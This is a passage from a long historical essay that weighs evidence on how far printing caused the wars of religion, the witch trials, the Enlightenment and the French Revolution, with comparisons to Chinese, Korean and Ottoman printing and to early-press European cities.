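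Something similar may have happened in Germany. Anuschka Tischer, another of the five historians in the 2018 discussion, says that many people before 1618 expected a confrontation and that the growing print media fed this expectation. Christoph Kampmann adds that each side feared the other was waiting for the right moment to attack, and so wanted to act first. If both are right, printed news could have helped to start the war by making it seem certain. But Mario Rizzo, in the same discussion, says that most people neither expected a war nor prepared for one. None of the participants tries to measure how much difference print made.

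### A witch-hunting manual and 553 cities

The *Malleus Maleficarum*, Harari's example of a harmful bestseller, is linked to violence much more directly than Luther's pamphlets are. Heinrich Kramer wrote it partly for judges, whom he urged to relax the usual rules of evidence. Earlier writers had described witches as members of a conspiracy with the devil, but few people outside a small circle of theologians and inquisitors had read them. Kramer was already hunting witches before he wrote the book. In 1484, his investigation in the town of Ravensburg led to the execution of two women.

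According to The India Forum (2025), research on 553 cities shows a "sharp rise" in witch trials whenever new editions of the *Malleus* or similar books appeared. The sociologists who did the research call the association modest. They studied Central European cities of at least 2,000 people and recorded when each held its first witch trial, if it ever did. About a quarter did. For each year up to 1650, they also counted the editions of the *Malleus* published anywhere in the previous ten years. This count averaged about one. When it was nearly three, the odds that a city would hold its first trial that year were about 30 percent higher, after adjusting for trade, religious battles, weather, local government and trials elsewhere.

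That increase is small in absolute terms. If a quarter of the cities held a first trial over 250 years, a city's chance of holding its first trial in an average year was about one in a thousand. Raising that chance by 30 percent across all 553 cities would add one or two first trials per decade. This estimate understates the book's influence if a first trial led to many others, and the study leaves out villages, where many accused witches lived.

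Cities also seem to have learned from one another. A city was more likely to start holding witch trials when others nearby had held them, and when it had trade routes to many other towns. Magistrates could read the same book and still decide differently. Free and imperial cities, which governed themselves, had nearly six times other cities' odds of starting trials. The odds for members of the Hanseatic League, a group of northern trading cities, were 82 percent lower than for non-members.

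The evidence that the book itself mattered comes almost entirely from timing. In any given year, the count of recent editions is the same for every city, so it can't explain why one city held a trial and another didn't. Anything else that changed over the same years, such as the law or the fear of heresy, could produce the same pattern. A better test is whether trials started sooner in cities near the printers, but the sociologists found no relationship with distance. They point out that books travel, so a reader far from the press could learn as much as one nearby.

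This is a reasonable explanation, but it weakens their answer to another objection, which is that printers may have issued the *Malleus* because people already wanted to hunt witches. The sociologists reply that only five of the nine cities where printers issued it held trials, and three of those five held none after 1489. But if books traveled widely, a printer would have been thinking about demand across a whole region, so a lack of trials in his own city doesn't show that customers elsewhere were uninterested.

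There is also direct evidence that officials used the book. Nuremberg's council consulted it in 1489 when considering charges against local people, and authorities in Trier cited it in the early 1580s to justify their trials. The book very likely shaped how such trials proceeded, but it is much less clear how many would have happened without it.

### Witch trials as advertising for a church

The economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ offer a rival explanation and say little about books. Ordinary people had long believed in witches. In 1258, the pope had to issue a rule to stop prosecutions, so people wanted witch trials two centuries before printing. Leeson and Russ attribute the later trials to competition between churches. Where Catholics and Protestants competed for the same people, each church could use public trials to show that it was better at protecting them from the devil. In Spain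 and Italy, the Catholic Church had no serious rival and could suppress Protestants directly, so it had little need to advertise in this way.

To test this, Leeson and Russ collected records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. They had no good figures for how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each place, so they measured competition by counting 424 battles in the religious wars. Between 1500 and 1699, each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8 percent more people being tried. After adjusting for permanent differences between countries and for trends across Europe, the figure was about 3 percent. Battles in the following two decades had no clear connection with trials, which is reassuring because later fighting can't have caused earlier trials. Bad weather, which other researchers had blamed for the trials,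 showed no clear effect either.

Battles are a poor measure of religious competition, though, and some countries fit badly:

| Country | Religious battles | People tried for witchcraft | Tried per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 104 | 16,474 | 1,373 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 9,796 | 9,796 |
| Netherlands | 54 | 369 | 246 |
| England | 65 | 1,197 | 326 |
| Italy | 15 | 604 | 50 |

Switzerland had both churches and many trials, as the theory predicts, but almost no battles, while the Netherlands had many battles and few trials. In the simplest comparison, the number of battles accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in trials. The study of 553 cities also gives mixed support, since trials were more likely after religious fighting in general but less likely in cities close to it. Cities threatened by an army may have had more urgent concerns than holding trials.

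Italy had far fewer witch trials for its size than Germany or Switzerland, even though Venice had many presses. This is evidence against blaming the press alone.

### Why the peak came so late

Kramer's book came out in 1487, more than seventy years before the peak of the witch trials began. Of the people tried during the great age of trials, 60 percent faced court between 1560 and 1630. Leeson and Russ found almost no trials in Europe around 1500, when several editions were already on sale. Printers had issued roughly half of the 28 known editions by 1520, then issued no new ones for about half a century. Trials rose steeply from about 1555, but the next wave of editions began only in 1574. Those later editions can't have started the rise, though they may have kept the trials going or spread them to new places.

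Defenders of the book's importance can say that ideas take time to have an effect. Old copies stayed in use, and more than 800 survive today. Emperor Charles V's new criminal code of 1532 punished harmful magic with death, and rulers later hired specialists in witch trials who had studied the manuals. A slow influence is plausible, but the study of 553 cities doesn't test for it. The sociologists looked at editions from the previous five, ten or twenty years, so an influence that took seventy years would not show up in their results.

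The dates fit Leeson and Russ's explanation better, but not perfectly. Trials began to rise in the 1520s, soon after Luther's protest, surged around the time of the Peace of Augsburg, and fell after 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia fixed which church each German territory would have. But the two highest peaks, around 1590 and 1610, came during the Empire's long peace, when there were fewer battles. Leeson and Russ call these years a religious cold war, in which the churches still competed without fighting. They may be right, but then their count of battles does not measure that competition in the years when trials peaked.

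If religious competition did drive the trials, printing may have contributed to them more through Luther's pamphlets than through Kramer's manual. The pamphlets helped create the rival churches, whose clergy and rulers then had a reason to hunt witches. But that path has several uncertain steps, and as with the wars, each one reduces the share of the harm that can be attributed to printing.

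## Did printing cause the Enlightenment and the French Revolution?

Senator Hawley's claim that the press led to greater liberty needs as long a chain of causes as the claim that it led to the Thirty Years' War. In the usual version, printers spread the works of Voltaire, Rousseau and the other *philosophes*, who criticized the Church and the crown in the name of reason, and readers took up their ideas and overthrew the old order in 1789. The Revolution was also less clearly good than Hawley's word "liberty" suggests, since it produced both the Declaration of the Rights of Man and the Terror.

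The French historian Daniel Mornet gave this story its classic form in 1933. He thought that the new ideas had spread from the educated classes to the common people and from Paris to the provinces, and that they had spread everywhere after 1770. But he wrote that ideas determined the Revolution only "in part", and he accepted that political causes came first. His earlier research also counted against the simplest version of the story. After surveying 500 private libraries, he reported in 1910 that hardly anyone had read Rousseau's *Social Contract* and that people preferred sentimental novels and adventure stories.

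### "Philosophical" books

The American historian Robert Darnton thought Mornet had looked in the wrong place, because people rarely listed forbidden books in library catalogs. Publishers just outside France printed such books and smuggled them in. One was the Société typographique de Neuchâtel (STN), in a Swiss principality that belonged to the king of Prussia. The STN was not an exceptional business, but its papers survived by accident, according to BSECS's *French Book Trade database*. They include about 50,000 letters.

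Booksellers called all forbidden books "philosophical", whether they were atheist treatises, pornography or scandalous lives of the king's mistresses. The authorities could brand a porter caught with such books and send him to the galleys, so smugglers hid the unbound sheets among those of respectable works. One retailer asked the STN to "marry" the erotic novel *Fanny Hill* to the Gospel, according to The New York Review of Books.

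Darnton counted the orders that a sample of French booksellers placed for forbidden works. They came to 28,212 copies of 457 works, according to FBTEE's *Project design notes*. The most popular was *The Year 2440*, a utopian novel by Louis-Sébastien Mercier. A scandalous biography of Madame du Barry, Louis XV's mistress, came second, the Baron d'Holbach's atheist *System of Nature* third, and Rousseau's collected works only 23rd.

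From this list, Darnton developed a different account of how books could have contributed to the Revolution. Readers only had to lose respect for the monarchy, without necessarily wanting a republic, and he thought nothing destroyed respect as well as libel. In 1787, the finance minister Calonne proposed a tax reform that could have rescued the crown from its debts. In Darnton's view, scurrilous pamphlets and old fantasies about Louis XV's sex life turned the public against Calonne. This is easier to believe than the idea that the *Social Contract* converted the nation, but it depends on what people thought after reading the libels, which booksellers' orders don't record.

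### Do books make revolutions?

The French historian Roger Chartier had already raised this problem in 1991, in response to the articles in which Darnton first made his argument. In a chapter of *The Cultural Origins of the French Revolution* titled "Do Books Make Revolutions?", he tentatively answered that they don't, at least not by themselves. He accepted that libels against the monarchy had multiplied after 1770 but doubted that they had much effect, because sales figures don't show how people read them. Someone can enjoy a dirty story about the king and still be a loyal subject. Chartier found some disenchantment with the monarchy in the petitions that French communities drew up in 1789, but the petitioners still praised the king as the father of his people.

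The buyers of the *Encyclopédie* are another reason to doubt that books determine what their readers believe. A list of 137 subscribers survives from Besançon. Half were clergymen or nobles, whose privileges the Revolution would soon abolish. Some nobles did support the Revolution in 1789, so the list doesn't prove that the *Encyclopédie* had no political effect. But owning the *Encyclopédie* was clearly a poor guide to a person's interests.

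Chartier suggested that printing could also have mattered by changing how people read. When books were rare and expensive, people treated them with reverence. As cheap editions multiplied, people read more casually and critically, and perhaps learned to treat authority the same way. If so, the number of books mattered more than their contents, and even a loyal or pious book could have contributed. The idea is attractive, but nobody has found a good way to measure the effect.

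He also emphasized salons, cafés and periodicals, where people could discuss public affairs outside state control. The New York Review of Books objected that these forums were less equal than the theory requires. For example, when Rousseau arrived at one Paris salon, his hosts showed him to the servants' quarters.

Chartier suggests that the Revolution "invented the Enlightenment". The revolutionaries needed respectable predecessors, so they grouped together writers who had disagreed about a great deal, including Voltaire, Rousseau, Mably and Raynal, and presented them all as having prepared the break with the old order. A historian who starts from these writers and asks how they led to 1789 is repeating the revolutionaries' own account of the Revolution's origins.

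Taken literally, this goes too far, because people in the 1760s knew there was a movement of *philosophes*, and the authorities banned their books. But the warning about selection is sound, and it applies to anyone who argues from the history of printing. If we look only at books that seem to point toward the Revolution, we will find plenty, whether or not they had any influence. It is fairer to count all the books people bought.

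### What the French bought

Simon Burrows and Mark Curran tried to do this for the STN. Their online database, published in 2012, covers 413,000 sales of about 4,000 editions. Burrows later collected records of books that French printers were licensed to reprint in the same years. The table compares the top five titles in each set of records.

| Rank | Forbidden books that French dealers ordered from the STN (Darnton) | All STN sales in Europe (Burrows and Curran) | Licensed reprints in France, 1778–1789 (Burrows) |
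|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *The Year 2440*, a utopian novel | A pamphlet about a Genevan court case (16,787) | *Journée du Chrétien*, daily prayers (160,650) |
| 2 | *Anecdotes* of Madame du Barry | Mercier's *Tableau de Paris* (14,076) | *Ange Conducteur*, prayers to a guardian angel (125,400) |
| 3 | D'Holbach's *System of Nature* | Mercier's *Destruction de la Ligue* (10,188) | *Comptes faits*, tables for doing accounts (78,300) |
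| 4 | Mercier's *Tableau de Paris* | A pamphlet about Geneva's politics (8,428) | *The Imitation of Christ* (66,300) |
| 5 | Raynal's *History of the Two Indies* | A summary of Bible history with a catechism (6,815) | *Instructions Chrétiennes pour les Jeunes Gens* (48,800) |

The middle column mostly reflects what the STN had printed itself, so it doesn't refute Darnton. Darnton (2012) pointed out in *Review of The French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe, 1769-1794* that the top title was a 72-page pamphlet that one of the parties to the court case had paid the STN to print. Without the STN's own editions, *The Year 2440* and the du Barry biography are both near the top again, with 2,006 and 1,489 copies.

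The two sides also disagree about whether to count orders or sales. Darnton prefers orders, because booksellers could ask for any book, while the STN could sell only what it had and often ran out. Burrows replies that experienced booksellers mostly ordered from the STN's catalogs, so their orders also depended on what it had. A few orders were even for books that nobody ever published, including two obscene libels about Queen Marie-Antoinette that one dealer requested. The STN's accounts contain no such libel about her until May 1790, ten months after the fall of the Bastille. Historians had often blamed libels about the queen for discrediting the monarchy. Darnton's argument does not depend on them, because the libels on his bestseller list were mostly about Louis XV and the people around him, but Louis XV had died fifteen years before the Revolution.

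Neither method can make one Swiss publisher's archive representative of the whole French market. The STN sold very little in Paris, where booksellers regarded it as a pirate, and many of its customers were wholesalers who resold the books in unknown places. Burrows first believed the archive was representative, but he changed his mind when the database showed how much of the trade was in Swiss and Protestant books. He turned to French government records instead.

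Burrows (2017), in *Forgotten Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*, agrees with Darnton that about half of the books sold in France were in some way illegal. But he calculates that well over three-quarters of the illegal books were pirated copies of permitted works. Between 1777 and 1780, inspectors visited bookshops to legalize pirated copies by stamping them. In Besançon, a town of 32,000 people, they found 18,730 copies of the *Ange Conducteur*. One bookseller there, Jean-Félix Charmet, had 5,275 of them. Darnton had used Charmet's brother Charles-Antoine as an example of a dealer in forbidden books. Over nearly twenty years, Charles-Antoine and then his widow, who continued the business, bought 1,661 forbidden volumes from the STN. Fewer than a tenth of those were sexual and political libels.

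The right-hand column of the table exaggerates this contrast, because nobody could get a license for a forbidden book. Burrows's estimate for the whole trade is a better guide. He thinks just under three million forbidden books of Darnton's kind entered circulation in France in the twenty years before the Revolution, compared with 50 to 60 million books printed in French across Europe. Forbidden books were therefore about one in twenty, and somewhat more within France, since many of the 50 to 60 million went to readers elsewhere.

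Three million copies is about ten times as many as Luther had sold by 1520, and few historians think his pamphlets were too rare to matter, so even a share of one in twenty could have mattered. The count is better evidence against the idea that French reading as a whole was leading people toward revolution, since most of what they bought would have taught them religion or practical skills such as arithmetic.

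The dates are also a problem for Darnton's argument. New French regulations restricted piracy in 1777, and he himself accepts that the government virtually closed the market to Swiss publishers in June 1783. If the supply of forbidden books from abroad fell in the years just before the Revolution, their influence must have come mainly from books that people already owned, or from new ones printed or smuggled by other routes.

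### The *Encyclopédie* and the growth of cities

The economists Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer studied a different benefit of the Enlightenment, economic growth. Their *Human Capital and Industrialization* (working paper 2014, journal version 2015) used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* to find out where people interested in science and technology lived. The STN's archive contains a secret list of subscriptions to a cheaper edition, which came out between 1777 and 1779. Its 39 volumes cost about as much as a carpenter earned in 26 weeks. Of the 8,011 subscriptions, 7,081 were in France.

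The economists compared 193 French cities, of which 85 had subscribers. Between 1750 and 1850, cities with subscribers grew by about 67 percent on average, and those without by about 30 percent. Larger cities were more likely to have subscribers, so they also adjusted for population, geography, and whether a city had an early university or press. A city with many subscribers for its size still ended up about 35 percent larger than a similar city with none. Between 1700 and 1750, before French industry took off, there was no clear difference in growth.

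Subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* probably show where an educated elite lived before Diderot and d'Alembert began their work. Cities that had a scientific society before 1750 had almost four times as many subscribers per person as other cities, and a city's share of Huguenots (French Protestants) in 1670 also predicted its subscriptions a century later. The authors reject the idea that the *Encyclopédie* made cities grow, and the dates also count against it, because the edition came out more than 25 years after the start of the period in which they measured growth.

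Squicciarini and Voigtländer think this elite helped bring in new machinery. In a survey of more than 14,000 firms from the 1840s, places with many subscribers had higher wages, especially in innovative industries such as textiles. The elite may also have been richer and better able to invest. The economists found that noble families, their measure of wealth, didn't predict growth on their own, but accept that access to money probably played some part.

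Two of the study's minor results bear more directly on printing. Cities that bought more of the STN's other books didn't grow faster, and neither did cities where more people could read. If reading helped French industry, it seems to have helped through a small number of people with technical interests. The study can't show whether those people would have learned as much from letters, lectures and visits to workshops.

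### Can a cause take three hundred years?

About 250 years separate Gutenberg's Bible from the early Enlightenment, and 334 separate it from the Revolution. In that time, much else changed:

- Postal services that had begun by carrying messages for kings opened to private letters, so scholars and merchants in different countries could write to each other regularly.
- Periodicals appeared. Germans could buy a weekly newspaper from the early seventeenth century, France had one by 1631, and Paris got its first daily in 1777.
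- French censors became more flexible. They tacitly permitted thousands of editions on condition that the title page gave a false, usually foreign, place of publication.
- The share of French men who could sign the marriage register rose from under a third in the 1680s to nearly half in the 1780s.

The crown had also run up enormous debts, partly by helping the American colonies win independence, and the harvest of 1788 was bad.

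Eisenstein explained the delay by arguing that the effects of printing accumulated. Because printed texts survived in many copies, each generation could start from what earlier ones had published, and a small advantage could become a large one over two or three centuries. Some of the changes in the list above are also partly results of printing. Newspapers of any size could not exist without presses, and cheap books gave people more reason to learn to read. The influence of these changes therefore doesn't rule out printing as a cause.

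The counterfactual supports her on some of the steps. A scribe copying two volumes a year would have needed roughly 150,000 years to produce that one cheap edition of the *Encyclopédie*. But each later step also had causes other than printing. Churches taught children to read so that they would know their catechism, and kings set up postal relays to govern their kingdoms. These causes reduce printing's share of the credit, as other causes did for the wars of religion.

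The accumulation of printed books also doesn't favor one side. The *Ange Conducteur*, a devotional book, first appeared in 1681 and was still selling in the mid-nineteenth century. Printing preserved it as well as it preserved Voltaire, and printers made far more copies of it than of most works of philosophy. Someone in 1700 who knew that printed books would keep accumulating could have predicted a more devout France as reasonably as a revolutionary one.

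The accumulated number of printed books doesn't explain much either. Buringh and Van Zanden estimate that 56 percent of the books Europeans printed before 1800 came out in the eighteenth century. Most of the accumulation was therefore recent, and it came from growth in the number of readers and in what they could afford, as well as from the printing press.

If printing's effects built up steadily from the first presses, we might expect French cities with printers before 1500 to have had an advantage later. Squicciarini and Voigtländer found no sign that these cities grew faster between 1750 and 1850. This is only weak evidence against Eisenstein, because books traveled and population growth is not the same as enlightenment. But it means nobody has yet detected the accumulated effect in the French data where it should be easiest to see.

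A slow cause is also bad at explaining dates, and the number of years since the first press didn't decide when the French and the English overthrew their kings. Paris had printers for 319 years before the Revolution. England got its first press six years after Paris did, but the English tried and executed their king in 1649, well over a century before the French did.

Printing probably had its clearest effect on the Revolution in the months before it began. In July 1788, the government was close to bankruptcy and preparing to call the Estates General, an assembly that had not met since 1614. It invited the public to send in opinions on how the assembly should work, and writers responded with thousands of pamphlets. The best known, *What Is the Third Estate?* by the clergyman Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, came out in January 1789 and argued that the commoners were the nation. Five months later,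 the commoners' deputies declared themselves the National Assembly. Scribes could not have made enough copies for a national debate on that scale in under a year, so printing very likely affected what the commoners demanded and how quickly they organized. But the political crisis had already begun when the pamphlets were written, and the crown had asked for opinions because it needed money.

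## What happened where printing came early, late or in another form?

Most of western Europe had presses within about thirty years of Gutenberg's Bible, so comparing European countries tells us little about what would have happened without them. The history varies more elsewhere. The Chinese were printing books more than five centuries before Gutenberg, the Koreans had metal type before he did, and Ottoman Muslims copied nearly all their books by hand until the nineteenth century. If printing leads to schism or economic growth only under certain conditions, these cases may help identify those conditions.

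### Why Chinese printers preferred wood

The oldest surviving printed book with a date is a Buddhist scripture from China, printed from carved wooden blocks in 868. To print a page this way, a copyist writes it on thin paper, and a carver pastes the paper face down on a block and cuts away everything except the strokes. The printer then inks the block, lays a sheet on it and rubs the back with a brush. In the 1040s, a craftsman named Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay, but most Chinese printers kept using carved blocks until the nineteenth century.

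Angeles (2016), in *The great divergence and the economics of printing*, argues that the limited use of movable type in China was a rational choice given the writing system, rather than a missed opportunity. A European printer needed only a hundred or so different letters and signs, while a Chinese printer needed thousands of characters, many of which he would hardly ever use.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that carving a page costs 3 coins and setting it in type costs 1, so type saves 2 coins a page. If a set of European type costs 1,000 coins, it pays for itself after 500 pages. If a set of Chinese type costs 20,000, it takes 10,000 pages. Reprinting favors blocks further, because a printer who has put his type back in the case must set each page again, while the owner of the blocks can reuse them. By the third printing, both have spent 3 coins a page, but the printer using type has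 also had to buy the type.

Blocks also reduced the risk of unsold stock, which had ruined the first printers in Rome. A Chinese publisher could print fifty copies and print more if they sold. The Jesuit missionary Matteo Ricci, who lived in China around 1600, noticed this advantage. He also thought that a Chinese carver finished a page about as quickly as a European compositor. If he was right, the example exaggerates the cost of carving.

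People needed so little capital that they could start a publishing business almost anywhere. Kai-wing Chow's *Publishing, Culture, and Power in Early Modern China* (2004) describes a commercial boom in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. Cynthia Brokaw's *Commerce in Culture* (2007) examines families in Sibao, a cluster of mountain villages in the southeast, who printed schoolbooks, medical manuals and fiction and sold them across southern China. Angeles still thinks that Europeans produced far more books than the Chinese did, but Chinese output is hard to count because a publisher could keep printing from the same blocks for decades.

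Koreans were casting metal type by the thirteenth century, and Hippe (2015) asks why this led to no economic breakthrough, since Korea, unlike China, also had an alphabet. Part of the answer is that King Sejong introduced the alphabet only in the 1440s, some two hundred years after the first metal type, and educated Koreans mostly kept writing in Chinese characters. The court also ran the main type foundries, largely to supply officials with small editions of many different titles. Korea therefore never had the European combination of alphabetic type and private printers looking for customers.

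### Why China had no Luther

Chinese readers had plenty of cheap books by 1600, but no religious movement split the country as Luther's split Germany. Several differences between the two countries might explain this, and the table lists three other places that help to test these explanations.

| Place and date | Busy printing trade | Alphabet | State examinations | Several independent rulers | One dominant church | Lasting schism |
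|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holy Roman Empire, 1520s | Yes | Yes | No | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| Italy, 1520s | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spain, 1520s | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| China, about 1600 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Japan, about 1700 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |

The Chinese writing system is a better explanation for printers' use of woodblocks than for the lack of a schism. A carver could still finish an eight-page pamphlet quickly, and literate people could read it aloud to everyone else, as literate Germans did.

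The examinations are a more promising explanation. The Chinese government chose its officials by testing them on the Confucian classics, so ambitious men bought books to join the existing order. The political scientist David Stasavage proposes that Buddhist monasteries gave rise to woodblock printing, which led to more "commoners" passing the highest examination under the Song dynasty (960–1279). He counts a man as a commoner if nobody in his extended family had passed it in the previous five generations. If he is right, printing changed Chinese society by changing who could become an official. But Chow finds that commercial examination guides also spread rival interpretations of the classics, so studying for the examinations didn't make everyone agree. Japan had no such examinations in 1700, yet its large woodblock trade didn't lead to a schism either.

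A single government could also silence an author more easily. Luther survived because a prince protected him from the emperor and the pope, but a Chinese author who fled to the next province was still under the same emperor. The legal historian Ting Xu, in a study described in medieval.eu's *Medieval Manuscripts and Printed Books from China and Europe ca. 581–1840*, concludes that centralized censorship probably slowed the growth of knowledge and skills in China. However, censorship was fairly loose during the boom around 1600, and the harshest campaign came in the 1770s and 1780s. Italy also fits this explanation poorly, because it had many rulers and presses but stayed Catholic.

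I think the most basic difference between Europe and China was in their religious institutions. Luther attacked a church that claimed sole authority over doctrine throughout western Europe. In China, Buddhists, Daoists and Confucians lived side by side, and many people took part in more than one tradition. A popular new teacher would have added one more group, because there was no single church to split. So the lack of a Chinese Reformation isn't much evidence that printing was harmless to religious authority.

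China eventually had a religious war connected to print. In the 1830s, an examination candidate named Hong Xiuquan received a Christian tract printed from woodblocks. After failing the examination for the fourth time, he read it closely and concluded that he was the younger brother of Jesus. The Taiping Rebellion, which he led from 1850 to 1864, killed at least 20 million people. It began nearly a thousand years after the Buddhist scripture of 868, so hardly anyone would call it an effect of the invention of printing, although the tract clearly mattered. The same caution should apply to European wars that began one or two centuries after Gutenberg.

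### The missing Ottoman ban

In November 2023, Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, used the Ottoman Empire as a warning against regulating AI too heavily. "We overregulated a technology, which was the printing press," he told a business forum in Abu Dhabi, adding that the Middle East had banned it for 200 years. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that he attributed the ban to calligraphers who wanted to keep their jobs, religious scholars who expected false versions of the Quran, and advisers to the sultan who didn't know what the technology would do and wanted to see what happened elsewhere first. Al Olama sees the same worries in debates about AI.

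Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, found only two decrees about printing by Ottoman sultans from before 1800, and neither was a ban. In 1588, Murad III told his officials to protect two European merchants after people had seized their printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. In 1727, Ahmed III gave two Muslims permission to open a press. The usual story is that Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s on pain of death and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. According to Blair (2023), a historian who taught Schwartz, Schwartz traced this story through a long trail of citations to a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, who gave no source. Thevet had traveled in the region but knew no Arabic and was generally unreliable.

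Schwartz thinks the story that Ottoman sultans banned printing lasted because it was useful. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she writes that European scholars were looking for ways to express "their sense of Ottoman inadequacy". Blair adds that nineteenth-century Ottoman reformers repeated the story to argue for limiting the influence of religion. Schwartz also objects to asking why the Ottomans didn't print, because doing so assumes that everyone should have followed the European path.

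The missing decrees don't prove that there was no ban. The economists Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, note that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so we shouldn't expect to find Bayezid's there. They add that the license of 1727 promises to unveil printing "like a bride" and never hide it again, as if it were lifting a restriction. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, a blog post that collects many of the documents, concludes that there was "a ban in practical effect".

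Better evidence for a restriction comes from people who knew Istanbul. *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) cites a French naturalist who visited in the 1540s and reported that the city's Jewish printers were not allowed to use Arabic type. In 1634, a Jewish book collector who hoped to print there wrote that nobody used Arabic type "because the Turks do not want it". Istanbul already had a press when both wrote, since Jewish immigrants had opened one in 1493. Armenians followed in the 1560s. The authorities therefore probably restricted type in the Arabic script, which was used for both Arabic and Turkish, at least for non-Muslims. There was no general ban on the printing press of the kind Al Olama describes.

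Many Ottoman readers also don't seem to have wanted printed books. In the 1670s, the French scholar Antoine Galland saw an Istanbul bookseller who couldn't sell a copy of Avicenna's medical textbook printed by the Medici press in Rome, even though it was much cheaper than a manuscript. An eighteenth-century inventory, cited by Sabev, lists 810 unsold copies of that edition, along with 1,967 of an Arabic Euclid. This was partly because European printers made many mistakes in Arabic. A Quran printed in Venice in the 1530s was full of them, so the religious scholars in Al Olama's story would have had good reason to worry about false versions.

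His point about jobs has some support too. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who spent eleven months in Istanbul around 1680, wrote that no law prevented the Turks from printing. He said they held back because they didn't want to take work away from the city's copyists, whose number he put at an implausible 90,000.

### A sultan's reasons to restrict printing

Coşgel and colleagues think that the sultans restricted printing to protect their tax revenue. Muslim scholars taught mostly by word of mouth and told people that the sultan had a right to rule, which made taxes easier to collect. If people could learn from cheap books, the scholars would lose influence and the sultan would collect a smaller share of what his subjects produced. In the economists' model, his revenue is

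R(θ) = β₀S₀θe^(γθ)

Here S₀ is the economy's taxable output without printing, and β₀ is a baseline for the share the sultan can collect. The variable θ measures how productively people are allowed to use the press, from 1 (no use) to some maximum. Output grows in proportion to θ. If printing undermines the scholars, γ is negative and the sultan's share shrinks as θ rises. His revenue is highest when θ = −1/γ. If γ is −0.5, for example, he will allow uses up to θ = 2 and forbid the rest, even if his subjects would be richest at θ = 3. If γ is below −1, he will suppress printing completely.

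The same rulers were quick to adopt guns, which counts against the idea that the Ottomans simply disliked new technology. The model explains the difference. Firearms won territory and made it easier to force people to pay taxes, so they raised both output and the sultan's share. European kings, in the economists' account, had relied less on the Church for support since the late thirteenth century and so had less to lose from printing. A printer in trouble could also move to a neighboring state. By the 1720s, corruption had damaged the reputation of the Ottoman religious establishment and local notables had become more important, so a sultan had less to lose by licensing a press.

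But nobody has measured γ, and the economists chose their explanation knowing how each case turned out. The scholars also may not have had much of a monopoly to protect. Shafir's *The Order and Disorder of Communication* describes the many short handwritten pamphlets in the seventeenth-century empire in which people argued about whether Muslims could smoke tobacco or pray at the graves of saints. One pamphleteer, the Damascus scholar Nabulusi, wrote at least 280 works, which reached readers from Sarajevo to Baghdad. According to Ottoman History Podcast's *Pamphlets and Polemics in the 17th-Century Ottoman Empire* (2025), the pamphlets created a place for debate largely outside the institutions that produced official knowledge. If semi-educated people could already join in religious arguments, keeping out the press protected the scholars less than it does in the model.

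The pamphlets Shafir studied are also relevant to the Reformation. Although they weren't printed, they divided readers into hostile camps and led people to publish under false names, so pamphlet wars don't require printing. But the Ottoman disputes produced no separate church, and nobody can tell whether printed pamphlets would have deepened the divisions.

### What remains of Al Olama's lesson

The license of 1727 provides a rough test of what the supposed ban had prevented. It allowed İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam from Hungary, to print dictionaries, histories and scientific books, with a committee of religious scholars to check the proofs. Istanbul's Turkish presses produced only 33 books in the rest of the century, whereas European printers had issued about 28,000 known editions in their first fifty years. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real start of Turkish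 and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century.

The test isn't entirely fair, because the license excluded books on Islamic law and theology, and European printers had relied heavily on religious work. But the government lifted that restriction in 1802. In the decade after 1831, six new presses published 278 books, only 22 percent of which were religious. New schools and a government newspaper probably helped the trade more than permission alone did.

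The Ottomans' later decline is even harder to blame on a lack of presses. Eleven years after Selim's supposed ban, his son's army defeated Hungary. Coşgel and colleagues cite estimates that wages in Istanbul were already well below those in northwestern Europe in the early sixteenth century, when printing had hardly had time to cause such a gap. The Jewish and Armenian presses didn't produce a scientific revolution in Istanbul either, although both communities were small.

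The Ottomans probably lost something by adopting printing late. The geographer Kātib Çelebi complained in the seventeenth century that without printing it was hard to reproduce even one page of a map. The Ottoman case also suggests that a threatened profession can delay a technology without any law. But if Coşgel and colleagues are right, the sultans understood their own interests well, and a warning about excessive caution would not have changed their minds. Al Olama's practical advice to train officials to understand AI and to help workers retrain or retire early is sensible whether or not the Ottomans banned the press.

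### European cities with early presses

In a 2011 article that he also summarized for VoxEU, Jeremiah Dittmar looked for economic effects of printing within Europe. No one has income figures for most early modern cities, so he used population instead, since migrants tended to go where wages were good. He identified 205 cities that had a press by 1500 and compared their later growth with that of other cities. The adjusted column allows for size, ports, rivers, universities, capitals and other differences. Figures are in log units, so 0.19 means about 21 percent.

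| Period | Growth of cities with a press by 1500 | Growth of other cities | Difference | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1500–1800 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

Between 1400 and 1500, before the press could have had much effect, the adjusted difference in growth was small and not statistically significant, which suggests that printers hadn't simply picked cities that were already growing faster. Dittmar again found a large effect when he used distance from Mainz as an instrument.

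He says in his summary that cities with presses grew 60 percent faster in the sixteenth century, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. Their advantage was 21 percent over a hundred years, or about 0.2 percent a year. The two estimates for 1500–1800 differ partly because printers went to large cities, which tended to grow slowly. Only the adjusted figure allows for this. When he tested each century separately, he found a clear advantage only in the sixteenth.

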